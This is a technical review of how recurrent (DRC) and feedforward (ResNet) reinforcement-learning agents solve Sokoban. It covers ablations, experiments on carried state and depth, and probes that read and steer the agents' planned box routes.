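| Simple sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Yoshio Automatic | 52 | 28.8% | 36.5% | 2 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
| Xsokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |
| Mas Sasquatch | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | none |

The gains look similar to the one on medium levels, but they come from very few levels. In each of the first three collections, the improvement is four levels. The table also gives the best of several settings for each collection. This favours thinking steps, because chance alone will make one setting look better than the rest.

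The effect of extra thinking steps varies widely between levels. The agent solved one Xsokoban level only after 128 thinking steps, or 384 extra ticks. It solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved none of the 192 levels in six of the collections, however many thinking steps it took.

The Xsokoban level shows that the network can occasionally use far more time than it had in training, but this isn't typical. If the network had learned a general search procedure, its solve rate should keep rising as the number of steps doubles, at least on levels only moderately too hard for it. In most collections, the solve rate levels off almost immediately.

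### The zig-zag levels

The limit is clearest on the zig-zag levels, which are long but simple. DRC(3,3) solves them up to 15 by 15 squares but fails at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it has.

A person who can solve the smaller level can solve the larger one, since it only requires more of the same. The network fails on the larger level even with all the time it could need. To find out why, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the activations that represent a box's planned path, mainly on another large level. The network builds this path square by square, from both the box and the target. On large boards the activations weaken with each square, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak for the path to continue.

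Extra time doesn't strengthen a signal that fades along a path. If each square passes on 80% of its strength to the next, about 3.5% of the original strength remains after 15 squares, and the signal arrives at that same low level on every tick. Raising the share passed on by a fifth, from 80% to 96%, would leave 54% at the same distance. The real network is more complicated because its gates also depend on the signal, but the principle is the same.

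Taufeeque and colleagues made almost exactly this change. They changed only the weights through which the recurrent layers' outputs feed new content into the memory, multiplying them by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of a level with a dead end, which the original network could solve only at 20 by 20.

So the original network already had a method that works on larger boards, but training had made its connections only as strong as a 10 by 10 board requires. It fails at 16 by 16 because it cannot sustain a long path, and more serial computation cannot correct that. Even with the repair, the signal fades on much larger levels, and larger multipliers make the network unreliable. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer abandon a wrong path, while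 activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

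## Which parts of the recurrent design matter?

Guez and colleagues also trained versions of the DRC with one part changed or removed, a method called ablation. Changing the shape of the memory made a large difference, while changing or removing several other parts made little. But they reported no ablation of the carried state itself, so these experiments can't show how much of the DRC's lead over the ResNet comes from that state.

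### Stacking layers or repeating them

DRC(3,3) applies a recurrent layer nine times in each environment step. The same nine applications can come from nine different layers used once each, DRC(9,1), or from one layer used nine times, DRC(1,9). Arithmetic and serial depth within a step are the same in all three, but other things change. With the layer sizes of the replication, the three networks compare as follows:

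| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(9,1) | DRC(1,9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different recurrent layers | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Ticks per environment step | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Parameters in the recurrent layers | 446,400 | 1,339,200 | 148,800 |
| Numbers carried to the next step | 19,200 | 57,600 | 6,400 |

On unfiltered levels, Guez and colleagues found that DRC(1,9) did worse than DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1). DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended with about the same performance. They then trained the two stronger networks directly on medium levels. DRC(9,1) again started more slowly, but after 1 billion steps it solved 94% of held-out medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

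DRC(9,1) never applies the same layer twice to one observation, yet it performed best on the harder levels, so repeating shared weights within a step is not necessary for the best final result. Like the other two, it still carries its state from one environment step to the next.

DRC(1,9) also has the fewest parameters and the smallest memory, so its weak result doesn't show that repetition is useless. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a trained DRC(3,3) holds parts of its planned route in 59 channels spread over its three layers. DRC(1,9) has only 32 channels in its single layer, so it would have to store its plans more compactly. A fairer test of repetition would give that layer about three times as many channels, though this would also require more computation.

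DRC(9,1), by contrast, has three times the memory and recurrent parameters of DRC(3,3). Its higher score on medium levels could come from the extra memory, the extra parameters, or having separate weights for each stage of the computation.

Weight sharing may still help early in training, when DRC(3,3) was ahead. A layer that runs three times per step has to learn something useful for each run, and any improvement to it applies to all three. But the number of ticks also affects the board-wide summary, which each layer computes from its output at the previous tick. DRC(9,1) has only one tick per step, so its summaries are always computed from the previous environment step, which may also have slowed its early learning.

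### A memory shaped like the board

The flat LSTM, which stores its memory as a list instead of a grid, is recurrent in the same two ways as DRC(3,3) and, by Guez and colleagues' count, has about 5% more parameters. Yet after 1 billion steps it solved only 74% of unfiltered levels, far fewer than even the ResNet, which has no memory. The team concluded that recurrence alone was not enough.

A board-shaped memory helps partly because the rules of Sokoban are the same on every square. If the network plans to push a box right from one square, the plan has to continue from the next square to the right, where the box will land. A convolution can learn this as a single pattern of nine weights from one channel to another and apply it on every square. A fully connected layer between the same two 10 by 10 grids has 10,000 weights and has to learn the pattern separately for each position, so training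 on a corridor in one corner of the board would help it little with a corridor in another.

Trained DRCs organise their plans by square. Bush and colleagues could read an agent's plan for a square almost as well from the activations at that square alone as from the 3 by 3 patch around it. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights in the recurrent layers that extend a planned path by one square in a given direction. A flat memory has no built-in grid, so a network with a flat memory must first learn its own way to represent positions.

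But the flat LSTM had other disadvantages. A fully connected layer compresses the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200 before the first recurrent layer. The LSTM's three layers carry 1,200 numbers between steps, one sixteenth of what DRC(3,3) carries. Some of its poor performance could be due to lost detail or limited memory rather than to the shape of the memory.

In the team's experiments with five Atari games, the flat LSTM received the whole encoded image. DRC(3,3) scored clearly higher than the flat LSTM in two of the games, *Asteroids* and *Up'n Down*, and about the same in the other three. It had 2.9 million parameters, while the flat LSTM had 13.7 million. So a spatial memory can help even without the compression, but the benefit was less consistent than in Sokoban. These games differ from Sokoban in many ways, and the DRC curves average only two runs.

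### Simpler recurrent layers

Guez and colleagues also tried two simpler layers in place of the ConvLSTM, both still convolutional and recurrent. If $Z$ is the proposed new content and $O$ the output gate, as before, the new output of each layer is

$$\text{gated: } h_{new} = O \odot Z, \qquad \text{ungated: } h_{new} = Z.$$

In both the gated and ungated layers, $Z$ depends on the layer's previous output, so information can still pass from one tick to the next. The gated layer has half as many parameters as a ConvLSTM, and the ungated layer has a quarter as many.

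The gated version performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM. It has no cell state to hold a value unchanged for many steps, so the network has to recompute any information it keeps at every tick. The DRC's success in Sokoban therefore depends little on the protected long-term storage that LSTMs are known for. This makes sense in a game where the whole board is visible, because the network can check its plan against the board at every tick and restore any part that has been lost. The researchers suspected that the cell state might matter more in other games.

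The ungated version was unstable, and its results varied widely between runs. Some gating therefore seems necessary, but perhaps only because the network is recurrent. Applying the same weights hundreds of times can make activations grow, fade or change erratically, and gates help control them. The ResNet's skip connections serve a similar purpose, so it might gain nothing from gates. The 2019 team did not try adding them.

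Tests on a trained DRC(3,3) agree with part of this. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its average value at the first tick of every step. This lowered performance by 2.66% for the forget gate and 21.28% for the cell state. Replacing any of the other gates, the proposed content, or the output $h$ left the agent unable to solve any level.

Removing the cell state from a trained network noticeably damages it, but a network trained without a cell state does nearly as well as the original. Training can produce a network that does the same job another way, so removing a part from a trained network shows whether that network uses it, but not whether every good Sokoban network needs it.

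### Removing connections

The team also removed three connections from DRC(3,3), one at a time:

| Connection removed | Effect on unfiltered levels |
|---|---|
| Board-wide summary ("pool-and-inject") | Much slower early learning, same final performance |
| Feedback from the top layer to the bottom layer | More variation, slightly lower final performance |
| Shortcut from the encoder to the final layers | Little effect |

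The summary was a plausible explanation for the DRC's lead over the ResNet, because it lets distant parts of the board influence each other quickly. But the DRC reached the same final score on unfiltered levels without the summary, so the summary can't explain that score, though it could explain some of the early lead.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained network uses the summary in a way that fits this pattern. By the second tick, certain channels mark the agent's next move at the square where the agent stands. The summary then copies the move onto every square, where the final layers can read it easily. Without the summary, these layers would have to learn to find the move at each possible position of the agent. They could do so, because they receive the whole grid, but it should take more experience.

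Removing the feedback connection from the top layer to the bottom layer lets successive ticks overlap. Over 30 environment steps, this shortens the longest serial chain through the recurrent layers from 270 applications to 92. The bottom layer also loses access to the top layer's results, but final performance fell only slightly. Either 92 applications are enough for most unfiltered levels, or the agent uses only a small part of the longer chain.

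The shortcut probably made little difference because the encoded picture already reaches every recurrent layer at every tick. Removing parts one at a time can miss this kind of redundancy, since a part may look unimportant only because another part does the same thing.

All of these tests used unfiltered levels. The complete DRC(3,3) solves 99% of them, so small losses of ability are hard to see. DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) also looked equally good on unfiltered levels, but training on medium levels revealed a difference. The summary, the feedback connection or the cell state might also matter more on medium levels, but the team did not report testing this.

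### What still separates the DRC from the ResNet

Guez and colleagues explained the ResNet's lower scores by pointing out that feedforward networks, even if they iterate within a step, are "incapable of caching" partial plans from one step to the next. They attributed the DRC's performance to its capacity, iterative computation and spatial memory.

This explanation fits the result of DRC(9,1), which does well without repeating any layer within a step but does store its partial work between steps. Yet DRC(3,3) and the ResNet differ in much more than storage:

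| Feature | DRC(3,3) | ResNet | Tested separately in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State carried between steps | Yes | No | No |
| Gates | Three per layer | None | Only in the DRC |
| Weights within a step | Three layers, each used three times | 27 convolutions, each used once | Partly, with DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) |
| Board-wide summary | At every tick | None | Only in the DRC |
| Main convolution windows | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | No |
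| Where the observation enters | Every recurrent layer, at every tick | First convolution only | No |
| Channel marking the board's edge | Yes | No | No |

Where the observation enters the network may matter more than it seems. A late layer in the ResNet has information about the walls only if all the earlier layers have passed it on. The skip connections help only within each of the nine blocks, because every block begins with a convolution that they don't bypass. The ResNet therefore has to use some of its channels to preserve the map, while each recurrent layer of the DRC receives the observation directly and can use its own channels for the plan.

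Window size could also matter. A 3 by 3 window covers a square and its immediate neighbours, which matches the way boxes and players move. The ResNet's 4 by 4 window has no central square. The network can learn to ignore the extra row and column, but it must learn this separately in each convolution.

The team tested some features, such as gates and summaries, by removing them from the DRC. This shows whether the DRC needs them, but someone would have to add them to the ResNet to find out whether lacking them hurts its performance.

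Some evidence on the carried state comes from inside a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of the 59 route channels at each step, while still letting the network recompute them from recent input. This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels. So the trained DRC relies heavily on plans it stored earlier. But a network trained without stored plans might compensate, as the network without a cell state did.

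The 2019 paper mentions one DRC without carried state, the DRC(1,1) that selected the medium levels. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, close to the ResNet's score. This is weak evidence that most of these levels need neither memory nor a deep network, because the team did not report how long the agent trained, and Anokhin and colleagues later measured far lower scores for one-layer networks without carried state. However, those networks trained for only 50 million steps and had different final layers.

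## What happens when only the carried state is removed?

Agents without a carried state usually solve fewer levels, and those with only one layer solve almost none. Anokhin and colleagues showed this in September 2026 by training pairs of networks built from the same parts, which did about as much arithmetic per environment step. One network in each pair kept its state from step to step, and the other reset it to zero before each step. At the smallest of three computing budgets, a one-layer network solved 86.0% of unfiltered levels with a carried state and 3.2% without one.

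This is the closest available test of the carried state by itself, because the DRC and the ResNet of 2019 differ in many other ways. It is good evidence that the state helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by adding serial computation. A shallow convolutional network without a state also can't relate distant parts of the board, and a memoryless network from 2019 solved far more than 3.2% of levels.

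### How the experiment works

The networks consist of ConvLSTM modules that Anokhin and colleagues call experts. Each network has $L$ layers in sequence and $E$ experts side by side in each layer, and each expert has $d$ channels, which is its width. Each layer adds up its experts' outputs and divides the sum by $\sqrt{E}$, so that the result stays at about the same scale however many experts there are. The arithmetic per environment step is then roughly

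$$W \approx L \times E \times C(d)$$

where $C(d)$ is the cost of one expert. At a fixed budget, a network with more layers has to have fewer or narrower experts in each.

The combinations that the team tested fit a simple count of multiplications:

$$C(d) = 100 \times 9 \times (2d + 32) \times 4d$$

The factors are the 100 squares of the board, the nine positions in a 3 by 3 window, and the numbers of input and output channels. By this count, the small, medium and large budgets are about 130 million, 500 million and 7.7 billion multiplications per step. DRC(3,3) needs about 136 million, so the small budget is close to that and the large one is more than 50 times as big.

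Unlike DRC(3,3), these networks have no repeated ticks, so the only recurrence is from one step to the next. At the small budget, the best network with a carried state solved 92.7% of levels after 50 million training steps, compared with 91.3% for the version of DRC(3,3) that Chung and colleagues trained for the same number of steps. The two networks differ in their final layers and in how they normalise activations, but the result suggests an agent can do as well as DRC(3,3) without repeated ticks.

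In the networks without a carried state, every cell state is zero at the start of each step, and the first layer reads only the encoded board. The first layer therefore has fewer inputs to process, which makes the matching inexact for shallow networks. The one-layer network at the large budget does only about a ninth of its nominal arithmetic. That is still several times as much as DRC(3,3) does, so too little arithmetic can't explain why it fails.

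The team trained every network for 50 million steps on segments of 20 steps, with three random seeds. For each budget and number of layers, they picked the combination of experts and width with the highest average return in training. They then tested it on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels with the usual limit of 120 steps.

### Solve rates with and without the state

| Layers | Small, state kept | Small, state reset | Medium, state kept | Medium, state reset | Large, state kept | Large, state reset |
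|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 93.2% | 3.9% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 96.2% | 39.0% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 96.7% | 68.9% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The fairest comparison gives each type of network its best number of layers. The networks with a state then lead by 18 points at the small budget, 10 at the medium and 6 at the large. As in the comparison of the DRC and the ResNet, the gap in points shrinks as both scores approach 100%, but the ratio of their failure rates doesn't shrink. At the large budget, the best network without a state fails on 7.0% of levels, and the best network with a state fails on 1.3%.

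At every budget, even the one-layer network with a state beats all the networks without a state. A four-layer network with a state solves 92.7% of levels at the small budget, while a network without a state needs sixteen layers and about 50 times as much arithmetic per step to solve 93.0%.

Extra width does very little for a one-layer network without a state. Five ways to use the large budget on a single layer, from one expert with 1,024 channels to 208 experts with 64 channels each, all gave average training returns between −8.76 and −8.89. Extra depth helps much more. Going from two layers to four at the small budget raises the solve rate from 30.5% to 59.6%, while keeping two layers and moving to the large budget raises it only to 52.9%.

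Networks with a state do best with two or four layers and clearly worse with sixteen. At the large budget, the sixteen-layer network with a state reaches 88.6%, compared with 93.0% for the one without. This is probably a training problem, because a network with a state could in principle learn to ignore it and play as the other one does. The state can therefore only make a good policy harder to find.

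Anokhin and colleagues suggest that truncated backpropagation through time is a likely cause. This method traces outcomes back through the 20 steps of a training segment. With sixteen layers, the chain is 320 layer applications long, and the learning signal can fade or become erratic along it. Without a state, the chain is only sixteen layers long. The best number of layers for a network with a state may therefore be low partly because deeper networks are hard to train, and not only because the state reduces the need for depth.

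### Is the comparison fair to the network without a state?

If a ConvLSTM's cell state is always zero at the start of a step, the forget gate has nothing to act on, so a quarter of each convolution's output has no effect. The cell state also lets information pass from step to step almost unchanged in the recurrent network. In the published equations, the network without a state has no similar shortcut between layers, such as the skip connections of a ResNet.

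To check whether this mattered, the team repeated the experiment with ConvGLU, a simpler module that has no cell state. It is a 3 by 3 convolution followed by a gated linear unit, which uses one half of the convolution's output to scale the other half. The two versions of the network differ only in one connection, which feeds the final result of the previous step into the first layer. At the small and medium budgets, the recurrent networks again reached their best performance with fewer layers. The memory parts of the ConvLSTM therefore can't be the main explanation.

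The tests may also have put the networks without a state at a disadvantage, because each agent always played its most probable move. If a memoryless agent playing this way returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same moves until time runs out. An agent with a state might move differently the second time. Drawing moves at random from the policy, as agents do in training, would let both kinds of agent escape such cycles.

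The training returns help estimate the effect of always playing the most probable move. The best network without a state had an average return of 9.4, and the best ones with a state reached 10.2. In the FAR.AI replication, a DRC with a return of 9.58 solved 95.4% of levels, so a return of 9.4 probably corresponds to a solve rate slightly below 95%. Always playing the most probable move may therefore have lowered the memoryless agent's solve rate by one or two percentage points, out of a gap of almost six. It can't account for the failure of the one-layer networks, whose training returns were also very low.

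The team ran a parallel experiment on language, training networks to predict the next word or part of a word in web text. At the small budget, a two-layer transformer with a carried state did about as well as the best transformer without one, which had sixteen layers. The carried state reduced the number of layers needed in both language and Sokoban, but it clearly improved the final result only in Sokoban.

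### Two layers catch up with four

If the carried state lets a network continue its computation over several steps, a shallow network should start a level with a worse plan than a deeper one and then improve. Anokhin and colleagues tested this with Bush and colleagues' probing method, in which a simple classifier predicts the agent's route from its activations. They compared four networks with a carried state at the large budget. The networks had one, two, four and eight layers, and all had experts 256 channels wide.

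For each square of the board, the probe predicts the direction the agent will leave it, or that the agent will never go there. The team set the probe's threshold for each network so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct. They then measured recall, the share of the agent's actual moves that the probe correctly predicted.

At the start of a level, the four-layer network had higher recall than the two-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few environment steps, and their recall stayed about equal after that. They also solved almost the same share of levels. The pattern was similar for the one-layer and eight-layer networks, although the one-layer network did not quite catch up.

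This is what the serial explanation predicts, and it is hard to explain if the state only stores a finished plan. But the test used the 906 levels that all four networks solved, so it leaves out any level that a network failed because of a slow start. It also lacks a control without a carried state. A probe might find more of a memoryless agent's moves later in a level too, because the remaining route is shorter and easier to predict. The same measurements on the networks without a carried state would show how much of the improvement depends on that state.

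### Serial depth or reach across the board?

A one-layer network without a state is limited both by its short chain of computation and by how far it can move information, which is only one square per layer. If the player has to walk to a box five squares to the left, nothing the network has computed at the player's square after one layer depends on that box, unless the encoder covers the distance.

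The final layers do little to solve this problem. In the 2019 networks, the layer of 256 units had a separate weight for every square and could compare any two places. Anokhin and colleagues instead summarize the grid in two ways. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the board, which can show that there is a box with free floor beside it but not where it is. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the squares. It could put most of the weight on the player's square, but after one layer that square only has information about its surroundings.

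The training returns are consistent with this. The one-layer networks without a carried state averaged about −9 points. Under the usual rewards, an agent that never gets a box onto a target scores −12, so these networks had probably learned to push some boxes onto targets but could rarely place all four.

A carried state removes this handicap and also adds serial computation. Information about the walls and about boxes that haven't moved travels one square further with every environment step, so after seven steps it can cross the whole 8 by 8 playable area, even in a one-layer network. The 83-point difference between the one-layer networks at the small budget therefore combines two effects, which the experiment doesn't separate.

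The results at other depths suggest that reach is a large part of it. Without a state, the solve rate rises steeply up to eight layers, which is about the number needed to carry information across the board. Going from eight layers to sixteen adds 1 point at the large budget and takes off 1 to 3 points at the other two. The benefit of the state also drops sharply once reach is no longer a problem:

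| Budget | Gain from the state, one layer | Gain from the state, eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Medium | 89.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Large | 91.7 points | 3.7 points |

The gains at eight layers may underestimate how much the state can help, because networks with a state perform best with fewer layers. The gaps between the best networks of each type, 18, 10 and 6 points, are a better estimate. They are much smaller than the gap at one layer, but reach alone can't explain them, since eight or sixteen layers are enough to connect all parts of the board.

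Reach and serial planning may also be hard to separate in principle. A trained DRC extends its planned routes one square at a time, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also marks obstacles with negative values that hold a route back. In such a network, sending information across the board and working out a route are largely the same process. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes an older Sokoban agent with the same ambiguity, a network whose connected nodes exchange messages. More rounds always gave faster learning and better final results, but each round extends both the network's reach and its chain of computation.

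An experiment could still distinguish lack of reach from lack of serial depth. A one-layer network without a state would have full reach, but hardly any more serial depth, if it had the 2019 final layers or a convolution window that covered the entire board. If it still solved only a few per cent of levels after long training, lack of serial depth would be the better explanation.

### The memoryless network of 2019

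Guez and colleagues had already trained a similar network, the DRC(1,1) without carried state that they used to select the medium levels. It solved around 95% of unfiltered levels, while the one-layer memoryless networks from 2026 solved between 3% and 5%, even with far more arithmetic per step.

A single layer without a carried state is therefore enough for most unfiltered levels, and the 3.2% can't be a limit set by serial depth. The 2019 network had only three convolutions before the layer of 256 units, and the resets disabled its board-wide summary. Any information about distant parts of the board must have been combined in the final layers, which held about nine tenths of the network's 1.75 million parameters, judging by the published total.

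The pooled output of the 2026 networks is a plausible reason for the difference, although pooling usually helps. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) replaced the flattened output of a 15-layer convolutional network with global average pooling and tested it on 16 video games with generated levels. The largest pooled network scored 17% higher on new levels, with 35% fewer parameters. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the connection between the convolutions and the final layers as a bottleneck, and reports that pooling there works as well as or better than more complicated remedies.

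But a 15-layer network, unlike a one-layer network, has already combined information from across the image before pooling. Pooling could therefore help deep networks and badly hurt shallow ones, in which case a memoryless agent needs less depth than the 2026 results suggest. The state-carrying networks have the same pooled output and do well with one layer, perhaps because their state has spread the information across the board by the time they need it.

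Training length is the other obvious difference. The main experiments of Guez and colleagues ran for a billion steps or more, so their memoryless network may have trained for far longer than 50 million. Feedforward networks improve a great deal after 50 million steps. The 2019 ResNet went from 45% at that point to 96% at 1 billion, while the DRC, already at 93%, rose only to 99%. Stopping at 50 million steps therefore makes memoryless networks look worse than they would after longer training. This disadvantage is slightly smaller than the figures suggest, because Anokhin and colleagues lowered the learning rate over their 50 million steps, whereas the 2019 scores at 50 million come from the early part of a much longer schedule.

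Training for longer can also use computation better than making the network bigger. The replication's ResNet does about 144 million multiplications per step and trained for 2 billion steps. The best memoryless network of 2026 does about 7.7 billion per step and trained for 50 million steps. The ResNet used about a quarter fewer multiplications in total, yet it solved 97.9% of the test levels, compared with 93.0% for the 2026 network.

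The state may still be useful. A network that scores 95% fails one level in twenty, and the medium set was made up of levels like those. After training on medium levels, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of new medium levels. Some of that success comes from the training on medium levels, but it shows that a network with a state can solve most levels that a memoryless network failed ten times. A direct test would train both types of network on medium levels for a billion steps.

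### Would much deeper feedforward networks catch up?

Other fields use networks much deeper than sixteen layers, and so does some work in reinforcement learning. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained feedforward networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. Networks of up to 64 layers did 2 to 5 times as well as the usual four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, and more than 20 times as well in some long mazes. Depth again helped more than width, with eight layers of 256 units doing better than four layers of 2,048 in all three tasks where the team compared them.

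One maze is especially relevant to planning because a four-legged robot had to start by moving away from its goal to get around a wall. The four-layer network rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, as if the wall weren't there. The 64-layer network gave high ratings along the actual route. So a deep network without memory can learn something about routes that a shallow one doesn't.

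But Wang and colleagues trained their agents quite differently from the Sokoban agents. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets no rewards for progress and its critic learns to classify whether a given action and a given goal come from the same stretch of experience. With three more conventional methods, in which the critic learns to predict future reward partly from its own estimates, using more than four layers either didn't help or made performance worse. The Sokoban agents' critics also learn partly from their own estimates. Even with contrastive learning, depth did not help much when the agent had to learn from a fixed collection of recorded experience.

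Later work makes it less clear that depth itself is what these tasks need:

- Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic to predict when the agent would reach its goal. With 32 layers, their agent clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive one in 7 of 12 tasks. In a maze four times the normal size, it succeeded more than 80% of the time and the contrastive agent less than 30%.
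- *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that a two-layer contrastive network that learns from sequences of three actions does about as well in a hard maze as a 16-layer network that learns from single actions.
- *ANCRe* (2026) concludes, from tests with 16 and 64 layers, that standard ResNets make poor use of their extra depth. Letting the network learn where to place its skip connections made the depth more useful.

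With ordinary rewards, the main obstacle may be training. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that Atari agents' performance collapsed as they added fully connected layers after the convolutions. The learning signal faded on its way back through the layers, and more and more units stopped responding. They produced similar failures in image recognition by periodically shuffling the correct labels, which imitates how an agent's experience changes as it learns.

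Two changes fixed most of the problem: using an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account, and connecting the output of the convolutions directly to every later layer. With both, the agent improved on 90% of 57 Atari games. In the DRC and the 2026 networks, every layer similarly reads the encoded board, but the 2019 ResNet has no such connections. A deeper version of that ResNet might therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what a feedforward network can compute.

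There is little direct evidence on very deep networks trained with the actor-critic method in puzzle games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how actor-critic agents improve with more computation in two other games, but enlarged the networks only in width. In Sokoban, sixteen layers improved on eight only at the large budget, which is not encouraging for adding depth at a fixed budget. But the sixteen-layer networks were also narrower than the eight-layer ones at the same budget, and they had no skip connections between layers.

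Some tasks require memory that extra depth can't replace. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) studies videos in which cups change places and the viewer has to follow a hidden ball. The current image doesn't show where the ball is, so the model has to carry that information over from earlier frames. Running a model twice on the same input added depth but gave only 57.4% accuracy on one benchmark, while models that carried a state through the video could follow long games. By contrast, a Sokoban board shows everything the player needs, so a deep enough feedforward network could in principle work out the same plan again at every step.

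The large budget of Anokhin and colleagues would be enough to try this. A thousand 3 by 3 convolutions with 64 channels need about 3.7 billion multiplications, half of what the large networks use. Such a network would perform as many sequential steps of computation before its first move as DRC(3,3) does over about 110 environment steps. If it trained well and matched the networks that carry a state, that would be strong evidence that the state mainly provides serial computation. If it trained well but still fell short, the more likely explanation would be that keeping a plan helps an agent in ways that recomputing one can't, such as by making it stick to one of two equally good routes.

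## What plans can be read from each network's activations?

A simple classifier can predict where the boxes will go from either network's activations, often dozens of moves in advance. The DRC's plan grows and changes over several environment steps. The ResNet also forms a plan, despite its lower scores, but it does so from layer to layer within a single step and has to compute the plan again after every move. Researchers know much more about how the DRC builds its plan than about how the ResNet does, although they disagree about whether to call the DRC's process search.

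### Reading a plan with a probe

Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no box would leave the square again. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled all the earlier positions. If a box goes two squares right and then one square down onto its target, the first two squares on its route get the label "right" and the third gets "down". A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

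A probe then has to predict these labels from the network's activations. For a square whose activations are $g$, a list of 32 numbers from one layer's cell state, it computes a score for each answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The five weight vectors $w_k$ have 160 weights in total, and the probe uses the same ones on every square. It is so small that it can do very little planning of its own. The team trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others.

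Plain accuracy would be misleading, because boxes never cross most squares. If "never" were correct for 90% of squares, a probe that always gave this answer would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the actual cases that it finds. The macro score is the average over the five answers. The probe that always predicts "never" would score only about 19%.

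A probe can score well even if the network has worked nothing out, because part of the answer is predictable from the board alone. For example, no box ever leaves a wall square, and a box next to a target will often move onto it. The team therefore trained baseline probes on the raw observation of either one square or a 3 by 3 patch. The probes on the DRC's activations did far better in all three layers, so the activations at a square must contain information from farther away, already combined in a form that a linear probe can use.

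In the replication, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on their own DRC(3,3), using 192 numbers per square from the cell states and outputs of all three layers. On hard levels, the probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% for the direction of box pushes and 72.3% for the direction of the agent's own steps. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. The team excluded the first five steps of each level from the probe's data because the plan was still forming then. They also calculated F1 from all the answers pooled instead of averaging the F1 of each answer, so their scores are not on the same scale as Bush and colleagues' scores.

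### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses to choose its moves. For example, the critic has to estimate how much reward is still to come, and knowing how far the boxes have to travel helps it do so. A network could compute the boxes' routes only for the critic and choose its moves by some other method. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan, then checking whether the agent follows it.

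Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's own weight vector to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 25 in which three boxes stood next to targets and the fourth could take a short or a long route. Rotating and mirroring the levels gave 200 of each type. Normally the agent took the shorter way. The team added the vector for "never" along the short way and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. As a control, the team added vectors of similar size from untrained probes:

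| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because even a meaningless disturbance sometimes sent the agent the long way. The control's success rate varied greatly between untrained probes, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's path, but the trained probes did much better in every layer. After a successful intervention, the probe also decoded a new plan on other squares, which suggests that the network had replanned around the change.

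These levels were simple and had only two sensible solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves on ordinary hard levels, where adding a fixed vector did not work well enough. They instead changed the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value $\alpha$. With $p$ as the probe's weight vector, the new activations are

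$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

and they set the scores of the other directions to zero. Across about 24,000 attempts, the box moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time.

The network often resisted a change that would have caused an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall when the box would later have to leave that wall. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case success rate. For each position, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing such a deadlock. This raised the rate to 82.5%.

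The higher figure supports the deadlock explanation less than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time. Attempts at the same position are not independent, but the best-case rate would still be far above the average even if deadlocks had nothing to do with the failures. The 49.3% average better measures how reliably a particular change works. It is still strong evidence that the network uses its box plan, since the agent would rarely make the intended push without the change.

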